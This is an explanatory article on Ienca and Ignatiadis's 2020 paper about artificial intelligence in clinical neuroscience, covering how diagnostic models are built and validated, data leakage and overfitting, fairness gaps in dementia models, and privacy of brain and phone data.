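# Ienca and Ignatiadis on artificial intelligence in clinical neuroscience (2020)

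## What does the paper argue, and how was it received?

Clinical neuroscience covers research and patient care in neurology and psychiatry. Researchers in both fields increasingly use machine learning models, programs that learn from example data to predict an outcome, such as a diagnosis, from measurements. In their 2020 paper *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Neuroscience*, Marcello Ienca and Karolina Ignatiadis surveyed this work and asked whether its results meet scientific standards, which ethical principles it affects and what safeguards it needs.

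The paper appears on pages 77 to 87 of the April–June 2020 issue of *AJOB Neuroscience*, a journal of neuroethics, the study of moral questions in brain research. *Anthropomorphism in AI* (2020), which starts on the next page, is a separate article on the habit of describing AI in human terms, not a response to it. Ienca studies the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI and of neurotechnology, meaning devices that record or alter nervous system activity. A short biography on the European Law Blog also lists roles advising the OECD on neurotechnology and the Council of Europe on AI and bioethics.

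AI ethicists and neuroethicists had until then mostly worked apart. According to The Neuroethics Blog's *Neuroethics Meets Artificial Intelligence*, AI ethicists wrote about robot rights, transparency, bias and autonomous weapons, while neuroethicists wrote about mind-enhancing drugs, brain interventions, brain imaging and free will. The post's writer wanted the two groups to exchange information and did not expect them to agree.

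### From brain scans to a prediction

The Neuroethics Blog gives the detection of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans as an example of what these models can do. A research team might begin with MRI scans of several hundred people, some with the disease and some without. A computer represents each scan as a three-dimensional grid of small cells called voxels, each with a number for its brightness.

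The team also needs a label for every scan, either "Alzheimer's" or "healthy". Computer scientists call these labels the ground truth, though they can be wrong. Khosravi and Schweitzer explain in *Artificial intelligence in neuroradiology* (2023) that a label may come from an expert's reading of the image, from pathology or from following the patient over time. They cite an estimate that about 20 percent of radiology reports contain noticeable errors. Networks can tolerate some errors in their labels, but a model trained on labels from such reports may learn to repeat the mistakes.

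The model turns the numbers from a scan into a probability. Its smallest working part is an artificial neuron, for which Surianarayanan, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience towards the Diagnosis of Neurological Disorders*, give this formula:

y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the measurements, the w's are weights that set how much each measurement counts, and b is a constant that engineers call the "bias", though it has nothing to do with unfairness. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A weighted sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives about 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives about 0.12. If one of the measurements is the volume of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory that tends to shrink in Alzheimer's disease, its weight in a well-trained model would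 be negative, so a smaller hippocampus would raise the predicted probability of disease.

A deep neural network stacks many such neurons in layers. The input layer takes in the voxels, the hidden layers combine them into increasingly complex features, and the output layer gives a probability for each possible label. The network can pick out useful features from the raw image without anyone programming it to measure, for example, the hippocampus. This is also why people often cannot tell which features it has used.

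Training sets the network's weights. The program runs a scan through the network, compares the output with the label and calculates the error. It then works backward through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, a procedure called backpropagation, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times across all the training scans.

The team then tests the model on scans held back from training. A model that has learned accidental features of its training scans can do very well on those and badly on the test scans, a failure called overfitting. If the model passes, the team can give it a new patient's scan and get a number, such as 0.88. Before that number can serve as a diagnosis, somebody must decide how high it has to be for anyone to act on it, which depends on whether a false alarm or a missed case does more harm.

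### The argument

Ienca and Ignatiadis start from the data. Clinical neuroscience already relies on large volumes of information in different formats. To this they add three "unconventional" sources that were growing quickly when they wrote:

- Mobile health is the use of phones and wearable devices to collect health information.
- Digital phenotyping goes a step further and infers a person's mental or neurological state from such data. Oudin (2023) describes the digital phenotype as the "digital footprint" of a patient's interactions with the environment. Early studies in the 2010s, for instance, linked movement, as location and motion sensors recorded it, to scores on depression questionnaires.
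- Consumer neurotechnology is brain-recording equipment for sale to the public. Kellmeyer (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in Basic and Clinical Neuroscience*, mentions devices that promise relaxation or well-being through neurofeedback, in which users watch a readout of their own brain activity and try to change it.

A brain scan measures anatomy, a headband measures faint electrical signals through the skull, and a phone's location log does not measure the brain at all. No clinician could combine such different data by eye for thousands of people. Ienca and Ignatiadis see promise in using machine learning to make sense of these large, mixed streams of data.

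The benefits Ienca and Ignatiadis expect from artificial intelligence include new discoveries about the brain. Surianarayanan and colleagues point to large simulations in which neuroscientists can try out hypotheses. Ienca and Ignatiadis also expect better prevention and diagnosis in neurology and psychiatry. Kellmeyer's examples are predicting the onset of dementia, outlining tumours on MRI scans and forecasting epileptic seizures from electrodes in the brain.

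The remaining benefit is better assistive devices. Kellmeyer describes a brain-computer interface that lets a paralysed person operate a communication program. Electrodes inside the skull pick up electrical activity, and a deep network decodes it. He also mentions closed-loop neurotechnology, which adjusts its stimulation in response to neural activity, here to stop a seizure as it begins.

Ienca and Ignatiadis then say it is "still largely unclear" how AI-driven studies of the brain will meet adequate standards of scientific validity, and how these studies will affect the "normative instruments" of neuroethics and research ethics. In practice, those instruments include guidelines, consent procedures and review by ethics committees.

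Khosravi and Schweitzer show why those instruments might be hard to apply to data collected outside hospitals. When researchers reuse existing hospital scans, an ethics committee reviews the study and generally waives written consent, because the patients undergo no further procedures. This arrangement depends on a hospital, a committee and a defined study, but data from a headband or a mood app may involve none of these. Ienca and Ignatiadis write that companies mostly collect such data without explicit consent, or even without the user's knowledge.

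All three benefits are still described as potential, and they are what would justify asking patients to accept any risk. If a model fails on new patients, those patients still face the risk without the benefits that would justify it. So it makes sense to treat scientific validity as part of the ethics and to settle it early.

### Six concerns, as a later review lists them

The most detailed published summary of the paper's concerns comes from Surianarayanan and colleagues, who reviewed 185 publications on the links between neuroscience and AI. One subsection, under the heading "Methodological and Ethical Challenges" (the paper's own subtitle), contains six points that they appear to have taken from Ienca and Ignatiadis. The list is their account, in their order:

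1. AI systems can malfunction, and their results are uncertain. This causes problems of method and also of knowledge, since a user may not know when to believe the output.
2. Developers can tune a model too closely to the data they have. Over-optimisation and overfitting then distort the results.
3. It is unclear whether models should advise physicians or make decisions automatically.
4. Devices can improve life for people with motor or cognitive disabilities, but they also act with some autonomy of their own. That affects the user's cognitive liberty, the freedom to control one's own mental processes.
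5. Models reveal their results however sensitive or risky those results may be.
6. Gaps in what the training data cover can lead to neurodiscrimination, the unfair treatment of people on the basis of their neurological or mental characteristics.

This summary is useful as a checklist, but it is very compressed, and the original is clearer in two places. Ienca and Ignatiadis worry more about inference than disclosure. A model can infer something sensitive from data that looked harmless when a person provided it, such as a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The summary's point about sensitive results reads as though the problem were a program that discloses whatever it finds.

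The entry on neurodiscrimination is also narrower than the original. Poor coverage in the training data produces algorithmic bias, meaning systematically worse or unfair results for some groups, but Ienca and Ignatiadis also describe a harm that better training data would not prevent. A research project might accidentally reveal early signs of Alzheimer's disease in a participant, and an employer or health insurer might then obtain the finding. The person would suffer even if the prediction were accurate.

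The list of six points also contains no remedies, though half of Ienca and Ignatiadis's purpose was to discuss which safeguards people should enforce.

### What was new

Philipp Kellmeyer, a neurologist at the University Medical Center Freiburg, had discussed many of the same topics a few months earlier, in a November 2019 article in the journal *Neuroforum*. He calls the article his subjective view and does not claim that it is complete.

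Kellmeyer begins with shared agency. He imagines Maria, a 45-year-old woman with severe paralysis, whose implanted electrodes let her direct a service robot to fetch a cup of tea. The robot chooses its own path and grip. If it spills the tea and scalds someone, it is unclear whether Maria or the robot did it, which Kellmeyer calls an "accountability gap". He thinks people will need to understand how such systems reach their outputs before courts can settle cases like hers.

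Ienca and Ignatiadis argue that reading thoughts from brain signals will stay out of reach for now, because the measurements carry too little information about any one person. They still worry about privacy, because nobody yet knows what a company could infer by combining brain data with location, online behaviour and other records, or by pooling recordings from thousands of users. They also warn lawmakers that a special legal category for "health data" may stop meaning much if a model can draw conclusions about health from the way a phone moves.

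He is no more hopeful about bias. People choose and label the training data, so their prejudices can pass into the model, and he sees no easy way to remove them from either the people or the model.

Privacy, bias and accountability were not new topics in 2020. Ienca had already written about some of them, and Kellmeyer cites his work on consumer neurotechnology and on "neurorights", the proposal to protect the brain and mind through human rights. Ienca and Ignatiadis mainly added an emphasis on method. For Kellmeyer, a model's technical limits matter largely because they make blame hard to assign or spread human prejudice, whereas Ienca and Ignatiadis first ask whether the science is sound. This is a modest change, but it means they discuss overfitting alongside cognitive liberty, so readers from either field have to consider both.

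### Later use

Later authors have mostly used this framework without arguing over it. Surianarayanan and colleagues list the six points in one subsection and neither test nor dispute them there. (Their bibliography misnames the journal as *Neuroscience*.) Khosravi and Schweitzer's framing closely resembles that of the 2020 abstract: the promise of better diagnosis, then an overview of methods, then the ethical principles affected and the provisions that might protect them. The resemblance does not prove that they drew on it, and much of their material is different, such as their discussion of who may profit from hospital images and how few researchers share their code. An essayist for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also doubts, in similar terms, whether AI-driven neuroscience will keep to rigorous standards of validity.

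Ienca continued to work on the subject. Jotterand and Ienca's 2021 collection, *Artificial Intelligence in Brain and Mental Health*, extended it to philosophy and policy. In a talk summarised in European Medical Journal's *AI in Clinical Neurology* (2024), he rejected the idea that ethics exists only to police medicine and put hurdles in its way. He said that a large share of the world's population will have a neurological disorder at some point, which creates a moral obligation to speed up innovation in clinical neurotechnology. According to the summary, he wanted to remove unnecessary obstacles, but he also named privacy as the first of the "classical" concerns that still need an answer. The 2020 paper, then, is the work of someone who wants the field to speed up.

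By 2026 specialists had turned to more practical concerns. In *From promise to practice*, Shahrizaila and Brinkmann (2026) discuss AI in clinical neurophysiology, the branch of medicine that records electrical activity in the brain, nerves and muscles. They discuss a position statement from the field's international federation and list the obstacles: fragmented workflow, opaque governance, ethical liabilities and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily). Fragmented workflow and automation bias become problems only once clinicians have access to the tools.

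## Can the predictions be trusted?

Ienca and Ignatiadis wrote that it was unclear how AI-driven brain research would meet adequate standards of scientific validity. That same summer, Pedersen, Verspoor and colleagues (2020) argued in *Artificial intelligence for clinical decision support in neurology* that clinical studies had good enough algorithms and computers but usually too little data with reliable outcome labels. Later work mostly supports their argument, and also shows that researchers often test their models in ways that overstate how well they perform.

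### How a model learns the wrong thing

A brain scan yields thousands of measurements per person, but many studies include only about a hundred people, so some measurements can appear related to a disease by chance. Suppose a team has five ill and five healthy participants, and 10,000 measurements that are unrelated to the disease and as random as coin tosses. Each measurement has a 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰) chance of matching all ten diagnoses, so about ten will match perfectly. A model that relies on those ten will get every training case right but do no better than chance on new patients. With 100 participants, a perfect match by chance would almost never happen, but weaker accidental patterns would remain.

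Noise makes this worse. People move in the scanner, or answer a depression questionnaire differently on a bad day. Random errors like these weaken real patterns without making accidental ones less common, so the team needs more people to tell the two apart. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* (Ubaida, Haider and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that finding reliable links between brain measurements and behaviour requires thousands of participants.

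The diagnoses used as labels can also be wrong. Parkinson's disease can look much like two rarer disorders, multiple system atrophy and progressive supranuclear palsy. In *Assisted Parkinsonism Diagnosis Using Multimodal MRI*, Meindl, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2025) treat the uncertainty of clinical diagnosis as a problem in its own right. Wrong labels distort a model's test results as well as its training. If one test label in ten is wrong, a model that diagnoses every patient correctly scores 90 percent, and a model that has learned the clinicians' habitual mistakes could score higher.

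Hospitals also differ in their scanners, settings and patients. If one hospital supplies most of the ill participants and another most of the healthy volunteers, a model can reach high accuracy by recognising the scanner. This worry is realistic, because the scanning site accounted for most of the variation in the measurements in the autism scans that Ubaida and colleagues studied. Using a single hospital hides the problem but doesn't solve it, since the model may still depend on something peculiar to that hospital.

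### When test data leak into training

Testing a model on people held back from training reveals overfitting only if no information about those people has influenced the model. Such influence is called data leakage, and it is easy to cause by accident.

In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) measured how much difference data leakage makes. They used brain connectivity, or how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together, to predict age, reasoning scores and attention problems. Their program first picked the 5 percent of connections most related to the outcome, a step that should use only the training participants. In a dataset of roughly 500 young people, the correct procedure could not predict attention problems, with a correlation of 0.01 between predicted and actual scores.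 The correlation rose to 0.48 when the team picked the connections using everybody, including the test participants.

The scans predict age well, with a correlation of 0.80, and the same mistake raised it by only 0.03. So leakage distorts results most where the true signal is weak. It also had less effect in the largest dataset, which had nearly 8,000 participants. Some leaks barely changed the results, and one consistently made them look worse.

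Leakage can be subtle. A common method for small samples is to leave out one person, train on the rest, test on that person and repeat for everyone. If half of 100 people are ill, leaving out an ill person leaves 49 ill people in the training set, while leaving out a healthy person leaves 50. A useless program that ignores all patient data and gives a higher score when its training set contains fewer ill people will therefore rank every ill person above every healthy one.

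Ubaida and colleagues audited an autism model that was built in the field's usual way and had a reported accuracy of 99.9 percent. They found five data leaks, the worst of which came from two screening questionnaires. In those datasets, the "diagnosis" was a total score above a cut-off on ten questions, and the model received the answers to all ten. Removing the questionnaires lowered the accuracy by 36 percentage points. The developers had also used the test site to choose which version of the model to keep, which was another leak.

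The best system reached a balanced accuracy of 63.2 percent when every data leak was closed and each of 17 scanning sites was held out in turn. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on ill people and its accuracy on healthy people, so guessing scores 50 percent. In a separate test, a network was better at identifying who had been in its training data than at identifying autism.

Predictions look better for Alzheimer's disease, which visibly changes the brain's structure. Leming, Bron and colleagues (2023) report in *Challenges of implementing computer-aided diagnostic models for neuroimages in a clinical setting* that studies of Alzheimer's detection on public datasets found accuracies from 58 to 100 percent. Among studies that used one common type of network to distinguish patients from healthy people, and in which reviewers detected no leakage, the range was 76 to 90 percent,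 which is short of perfect but still useful.

### Internal, external and prospective validation

Internal validation tests a model on held-back people from the same dataset. Researchers often do this by cross-validation: they divide the data into five or ten parts, train on all but one, test on that one and rotate. If nothing leaks, this shows whether the model has merely memorised individuals. It cannot show whether the model depends on the local scanner or the local way of making diagnoses, because the test patients share both. (Engineers also use "validation set" for the data on which they tune a model's settings. That is part of building the model, and a good score there proves little.)

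External validation tests the finished model on patients from a different hospital, study or population. It can show that the model depends on local conditions, but one success shows only that the model works in one other place. If the model fails, the test does not reveal why. The data may also be old research records, with the incomplete scans and doubtful cases already removed.

Prospective validation tests the model on new patients as they arrive. Ideally the team finalizes the model and its cut-off beforehand, so nobody can adjust them after seeing the outcomes. This comes closest to real use, but showing that patients do better when doctors have the model's advice takes a trial comparing care with and without it. Bösel, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Neurology*, put external validation before prospective validation and want proof of efficacy, typically from clinical trials,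 before hospitals adopt a model.

### What a positive result means

A model can pass all of these tests and still mislead a doctor, because the meaning of a positive result depends on how common the disease is. Take an illustrative test with 90 percent sensitivity (it flags 90 percent of people with the disease) and 90 percent specificity (it clears 90 percent of people without it). A clinic applies it to 1,000 people, of whom 20 have the disease:

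| | Has the disease | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Cleared | 2 | 882 | 884 |

Only 18 of the 116 positive results are correct, or about 16 percent. The test is much better at ruling the disease out, since 882 of the 884 people who test negative are healthy. In a study with 500 ill and 500 healthy participants, the same test flags 450 ill people and 50 healthy ones, so 90 percent of its positive results are correct. Researchers often recruit roughly equal groups, so readers can easily expect 90 percent of positive results to be correct in a clinic, where the figure should be closer to 16 percent.

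A model can rank patients well by risk and still give them the wrong probabilities. Discrimination is a model's ability to give ill people higher scores than healthy people. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A model is well calibrated if its scores are accurate as probabilities, so that about 30 percent of patients with a score of 0.3 turn out to have the disease. Halving all of a well-calibrated model's scores would make its probabilities too low, but its discrimination would stay the same because the patients' order wouldn't change.

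If half of the training sample had the disease, the score of 0.88 in the earlier Alzheimer's example means odds of about 7.3 to 1. In a clinic where 2 percent have it, the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1. If the ill and healthy people at the clinic otherwise resemble those in the study, the patient's odds are about 7.3 to 49, a probability of 13 percent. Engineers can correct for the difference if they know how common the disease is locally, but a study that reports only discrimination does not show that they need to.

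Whether 13 percent is enough to act on depends on what the doctor would do next. Researchers can put this into a figure called net benefit:

net benefit = true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)

Here t is the lowest probability at which the doctor would act. If the next step is a harmless follow-up scan, worth doing once the risk reaches 10 percent, each false alarm counts as one ninth of a correct detection. The illustrative test then scores 18 − 98/9, or about 7 per 1,000 people, which is better than not testing. If the next step is a drug with serious side effects, worth giving only when the risk is above 50 percent, the score is 18 − 98 = −80, and the clinic should not treat people on this result alone.

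### The 2023 review of mental health studies

In *Methodological and Quality Flaws in the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Tornero-Costa and colleagues (2023) examined how common these flaws were. They searched four databases for clinical trials and observational studies that applied AI to mental health between January 2016 and November 2021. They included 129 papers containing 153 uses of AI, nearly half of them on mood disorders. They rated each for risk of bias, which here means systematic error in the results rather than unfairness to a group.

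The results were poor:

- In 57 of the 153 cases, researchers trained the model on 150 samples or fewer, and only 12 considered whether their sample was large enough.
- Only 21 reported external validation. Another 108 used internal validation alone, and 24 did not report how they validated the model.
- In 110 cases the data came from existing databases or from trials with a different purpose.
- Only one tested an existing model. The other 152 developed new ones.
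- The reviewers found a high risk of bias in the analysis of 139 cases, and a low risk overall in just one.

A high rating means that the methods could have distorted a result, though the result may still be correct. The search ended in 2021, so Tornero-Costa and colleagues mostly describe the field as it was when Ienca and Ignatiadis were writing. The worry about validity was justified for that period. The most important finding may be that there were far more new models than retested ones, because researchers cannot find out which models work if they hardly ever retest them.

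### Do schizophrenia models carry over to other trials?

Adam Chekroud of Yale University and his colleagues tested whether a model that predicts how patients respond to antipsychotic drugs in one clinical trial also works in another. Their study, *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (*Science*, 2024), was the kind of test that had been missing.

Psychiatric News' *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* reports that the team chose five trials with 1,513 patients in total. The trials had collected data in nearly the same way but enrolled different people: one recruited older adults, another much younger patients. The models used more than 200 clinical and demographic variables to predict who would improve after four weeks of treatment. Accuracy was between 66 and 77 percent within the trial that supplied the training data, but no higher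 than 50 percent on the other trials. Training on four trials and testing on the fifth raised it only to about 54 percent.

Chekroud thinks the models had learned the quirks of small datasets. He is unlikely to be biased against such models, since he wrote his doctoral dissertation on them and co-founded a company that uses data to match patients with treatments. He compares small prediction studies to phase 1 drug trials, the earliest tests in people, which clinicians know not to get excited about.

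The paper's explanation was that results depend heavily on context, so a model from one trial does not suit the patients in the next. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, suspected the simpler cause of too many variables. Chekroud's team had used up to 217 variables with at most 1,414 training patients in the pooled analysis.

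The Hieronymus team mixed together the patients from 18 placebo-controlled trials in the same archive, so that differences between trials could not explain a failure. They used 33 variables: 30 symptom ratings, age, sex and whether the patient received the drug or a placebo. Then they added more than a hundred variables of random noise. The balanced accuracy of one type of model fell from 61 to 53 percent, and that of another fell from 58 to 54 percent. These results are about as bad as Chekroud's.

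Without the noise, a combination of five models reached 60 percent after training on 384 patients and 63 percent after training on 4,384. It reached 68 percent on three further trials not used in training. This was a real external validation, but it favoured the models because nobody in those trials received a placebo and fewer patients dropped out. The models may also rely on the trivial fact that patients whose symptoms are already close to the cut-off for remission are more likely to cross it. Hieronymus and colleagues call their results "far from being clinically useful".

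Their reply weakens Chekroud's explanation more than his warning. Their models did at least as well on the three new trials as on held-back patients from the original ones, without the collapse Chekroud found. Differences between trials may still matter, but they need not make prediction impossible. The practical advice changes too, since choosing fewer and better variables costs far less than running new trials. But they share his distrust of a good score on the data that trained the model, because extra variables often raise that score while making predictions for new patients worse.

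### Newer tests, and where the concern remains

The best recent result comes from neurology. *Automated Imaging Differentiation for Parkinsonism* (Vaillancourt, Barmpoutis and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that uses MRI scans to tell Parkinson's disease from multiple system atrophy and progressive supranuclear palsy. The researchers recruited 249 patients prospectively at 21 sites in the United States and Canada from July 2021 to January 2024, used another 396 from earlier records, and set aside an independent test group. The model separated the diseases very well. Vaillancourt and colleagues also compared its predictions with autopsy results, a much stronger check than a doctor's opinion, and report that the two matched in 93.8 percent of the patients who later had an autopsy.

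The team also chose a useful question. *Novel applications of machine learning and computational neuroscience models to neuroimaging*, a March 2026 review, points out that doctors need help telling similar diseases apart, but seldom need help telling a Parkinson's patient from a healthy person. The main weakness is that Vaillancourt's team included only patients whom three specialists had independently given the same diagnosis. This gave the model clean labels, but it left out the disputed cases for which a doctor would most want a second opinion. EMJ's *AI Boosts MRI Accuracy in Diagnosing Parkinsonian Disorders* adds that the tool is not a standalone diagnostic and that its performance in community settings still needs testing.

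Prediction has had more modest success in psychiatry. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, from November 2025, describes models of antipsychotic response trained on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 people in a first episode of psychosis. The researchers tested each group's model on the other group. Balanced accuracy for predicting remission was 63.5 to 65.7 percent, close to its level within the original groups, and it held up when they cut the model to eight or nine variables. They also examined calibration and found a net benefit for decisions that require a probability of at least 50 percent. So a psychiatric model can carry over to new patients, though it is still wrong about roughly one person in three.

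Models can already be useful without being especially accurate when a disease leaves a visible mark. Leming and colleagues describe a tool at Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, that checks head CT scans for bleeding and moves suspicious ones to the front of the queue. A radiologist still reads every scan, but the median time to diagnosis fell from 512 minutes to 19.

The concern from 2020 remains strongest in much of psychiatry, where the signal is weak and the labels are disputed. *Machine learning algorithms and software tools for early detection and prognosis*, a September 2026 editorial, still describes validated biological markers and widely applicable prediction models for schizophrenia as limited, and says early diagnosis relies on clinical assessment alone. The concern also applies to neurology, where several of the parkinsonism studies in the March 2026 review had around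 100 participants and used only cross-validation. The recent successful studies used hospital scans, symptom ratings and other clinical records, and none tested the phone data or consumer headbands that Ienca and Ignatiadis had singled out as new sources.

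## Who could be treated unfairly or exposed?

Even a model that passes external validation can be much less accurate for some groups of patients than for others. More representative training data should reduce this algorithmic bias, but could make neurodiscrimination worse, because employers and insurers would then have accurate predictions about more people.

### How an average hides bias

Bias often starts when studies recruit participants. *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer's disease datasets*, from July 2026, covers 24 datasets, and in nine of them more than 80 percent of the participants were White. Developers therefore often have the least data on Black and Hispanic people, who most need a good test because they have a higher risk of Alzheimer's disease.

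The labels can be biased too. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, from May 2026, notes that unequal referral rates and delays in diagnosis affect medical records. Suppose doctors send patients from one group to a memory clinic two years later than everyone else. For those two years, the records list people with early dementia as healthy, and a model trained on them may treat early signs of dementia in that group as normal. Testing the model on the same hospital's records won't reveal the problem.

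A good overall score can then conceal the result. In this illustrative example, 1,000 patients all have the same disease:

| | Patients | Detected | Missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 900 | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| Minority group | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 870 | 130 | 87% |

A hospital that saw only the overall detection rate of 87 percent would have little reason to worry. But the model is four times as likely to miss a minority patient as a majority patient, and minority patients are a tenth of all patients but almost a third of those missed. If the model missed every minority patient, its overall rate would still be 81 percent. Developers who care only about the overall rate also have little reason to fix this, because detecting 18 more patients takes an improvement of 2 percentage points in the majority group but 18 points in the minority group.

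The obvious remedy is to report results for each group, but people disagree about which results should be equal. *Sex differences in Alzheimer's disease*, a review of brain imaging research, defines "equal opportunity" as equal detection rates among people who have the disease. A stricter standard, "equalized odds", also requires equal rates of false alarms. Neither guarantees that a positive result is equally likely to be correct in every group. In a clinic where 2 percent of people had the disease, the earlier illustrative test was correct for 16 percent of those it flagged. In a group where 20 percent have it, the same test would be correct for 69 percent. When the disease is more common in one group, no adjustment can make an imperfect test satisfy every definition of fairness, so someone has to choose which definition to use.

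### What studies of brain scans have measured

Ho, Charisis and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing fair and explainable machine learning for neuroimaging dementia pattern classification*, measured such gaps in MRI data from 9,007 people. Their model used the volumes of 144 brain regions to separate people with Alzheimer's-type dementia from those with normal cognition. To check whether unequal numbers explained the gaps, they assembled a smaller set with 142 patients and 142 healthy people from each of three groups: non-Hispanic White, African American and Hispanic. The groups had similar ages and the same proportion of women, and the team adjusted the measurements for differences between sites.

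After training on all three groups, the model still missed about 30 percent of the African American patients and 26 percent of the Hispanic patients, but only about 12 percent of the White patients. These are averages over 100 runs, and individual runs varied a lot. White patients had the lowest rate of missed cases even when the model had trained only on African American or only on Hispanic participants, so unequal numbers of participants can't fully explain the gaps.

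Ho and colleagues suspect that dementia affects the brain in partly different ways in different populations. Another possible cause is error in the diagnoses used as labels. The team did not match the groups on education, and in the records from which they drew the smaller set, Hispanic patients with dementia averaged 11.8 years of schooling, compared with 15.7 for White patients. People with less schooling tend to score lower on tests of memory and thinking, so doctors may have diagnosed some of them with dementia when their brains had shrunk comparatively little. Some of the cases the model "missed" could therefore be misdiagnoses.

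The team also tested a correction called RegAlign, which needs a small number of labelled scans from the underrepresented group. During training, it gives extra weight to difficult cases and to the rarer diagnosis. It also pushes patients' scores closer together across groups, and does the same for healthy people. This cut missed cases to 15 percent among African American patients and 11 percent among Hispanic patients, and White patients did no worse. It helped less when the main training data came only from White participants, with the model still missing 20 percent of African American patients and 11 percent of White patients. With Hispanic-only training data, false alarms among Hispanic people rose from 15 to 18 percent. The correction works well overall, but developers still need scans and diagnoses from every group, and many datasets have few from some groups.

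Leaving race and sex out of the data doesn't solve the problem either. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, showed that networks can recognise both from a brain scan. The networks were less reliable at recognising Black participants, and one test set contained only 17 of them. The researchers then trained Alzheimer's models on deliberately lopsided data, in which most patients were of one sex and most healthy people were of the other. The models did much worse on test data with the opposite pattern, which suggests that they had been using sex as a shortcut. The effect of race was weaker, partly because there were too few Black participants to make the data equally lopsided. The experiment shows that models can use such shortcuts, but it didn't measure how common they are in ordinary datasets.

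Some results are more reassuring. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, from June 2026, describes a large model trained on many brain scans and then adapted to particular diseases. Its performance was broadly similar across age, sex and race, and varied mainly between makes of scanner. But the developers compared each group's AUC. If one group's scores are all lower, a single cut-off will miss more of its patients even when the AUCs are identical.

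Corrections for bias can also overshoot. In *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan (2026) studied 757 people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. They measured "disparate impact", the rate at which one sex receives a given prediction divided by the rate for the other, so that 1 means parity. Their correction moved it from 1.167 to 0.823. This mostly reversed the direction of the imbalance and left it slightly further from parity, although they call the change a reduction in disparity.

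Better recruitment may help more in the long run. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, which supplied data for several of these studies, aims to draw 50 to 60 percent of new participants in its current phase from underrepresented groups, according to the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence-based biomarkers for the diagnosis and treatment of neurological conditions*.

### How old data can reveal a new condition

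In his 2024 talk to the European Academy of Neurology, Ienca was mostly concerned about what accurate models could reveal. According to European Medical Journal's summary, he used the term "neuro privacy" for the risk that someone mines old data for sensitive information. His example was digital phenotyping that identifies dementia from how people use their smartphones. He feared that employers and health insurers could abuse such predictions.

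A keyboard app, for example, might record typing speed to improve its spelling corrections. Years later, researchers could collect similar records from people with and without dementia and train a model to tell the two groups apart. The app's owner could then run that model on every user's old records. The users agreed to the recording, but they could not have known what it would reveal, because the model did not exist yet.

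The consequences of a prediction depend on who receives it. A clinic could offer a proper examination, while an employer could quietly pass the person over for promotion. An insurer wouldn't need an accurate model to benefit. Most people the earlier illustrative test flagged were healthy, but as a group they were nearly 70 times as likely to have the disease as the people it cleared, so an insurer could save money by turning them all away.

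Ienca also spoke about "brain reading", the extraction of private information from neural activity. Deep learning had become very good at reconstructing what people were seeing, and the meaning of words, from their brain signals. He did not want to stop this work, because the same methods could restore speech to people who have lost it, and he believed there was a duty to speed up useful innovation. He also worried that if healthy people use neurotechnology to raise their abilities above normal, those who can't get it may fall behind, creating a new inequality in cognition.

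Patients and doctors share some of these worries. *Ethical considerations for integrating multimodal computer perception and neurotechnology* reports 2023 interviews with 20 adolescent patients, 20 caregivers and 26 clinicians or developers. All groups worried about constant monitoring in private places and about the later consequences of a leak. Clinicians and developers in particular thought adding brain data to phone data could make both problems worse. The adolescents came from a study that already involved monitoring, so the interviews probably missed the people who object to it most.

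### Why removing names may not protect people

Hospitals usually remove names before they share scans, but a detailed head scan still includes the surface of the face. Khosravi and Schweitzer explain that software can rebuild the face from this data, and facial recognition may then identify the patient. Researchers can prevent this by blurring the face or deleting everything outside the brain from the scan.

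The remaining details can still identify someone. Suppose a hospital shares 10,000 patients' scans labelled with sex, year of birth and month of the scan. With 60 birth years, there are 1,440 possible combinations, or about seven patients for each. If the hospital also lists which of ten districts each patient lives in, there are 14,400 combinations, which is more than the number of patients. A colleague who remembers roughly when somebody went for a scan might then be able to find that person's record.

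Sharing only a trained model is safer, but someone can still use the model to infer who was in its training data, as Ubaida and colleagues' audit showed with an autism network. This is called membership inference, and it matters most when everyone in the training data had the same condition, because membership then reveals the diagnosis. Khosravi and Schweitzer describe a similar risk for programs that generate synthetic scans, though they assume an attacker who already has access to a lot of data.

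Patients could protect themselves by keeping their scans out of research. Khosravi and Schweitzer think patients should have that right, but warn that if many people use it, databases will become more biased. If members of minority groups have more reason to distrust researchers, they may opt out more often, which would make future models less accurate for them.

### Do brain data need special protection?

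Nougrères, the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, wants lawmakers to treat brain data as highly sensitive and to require informed consent for their use. There is a good case for this, because people can't withhold a brain signal as easily as they can choose what to say, and the recording may reveal a disease they don't know they have. Health privacy law can also miss the companies that collect such data. The main US health privacy statute, HIPAA, covers medical settings, but most data from consumer neurotechnology come from elsewhere, as Revision Legal explains in *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws*. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* (November 2026) that it has to do so case by case.

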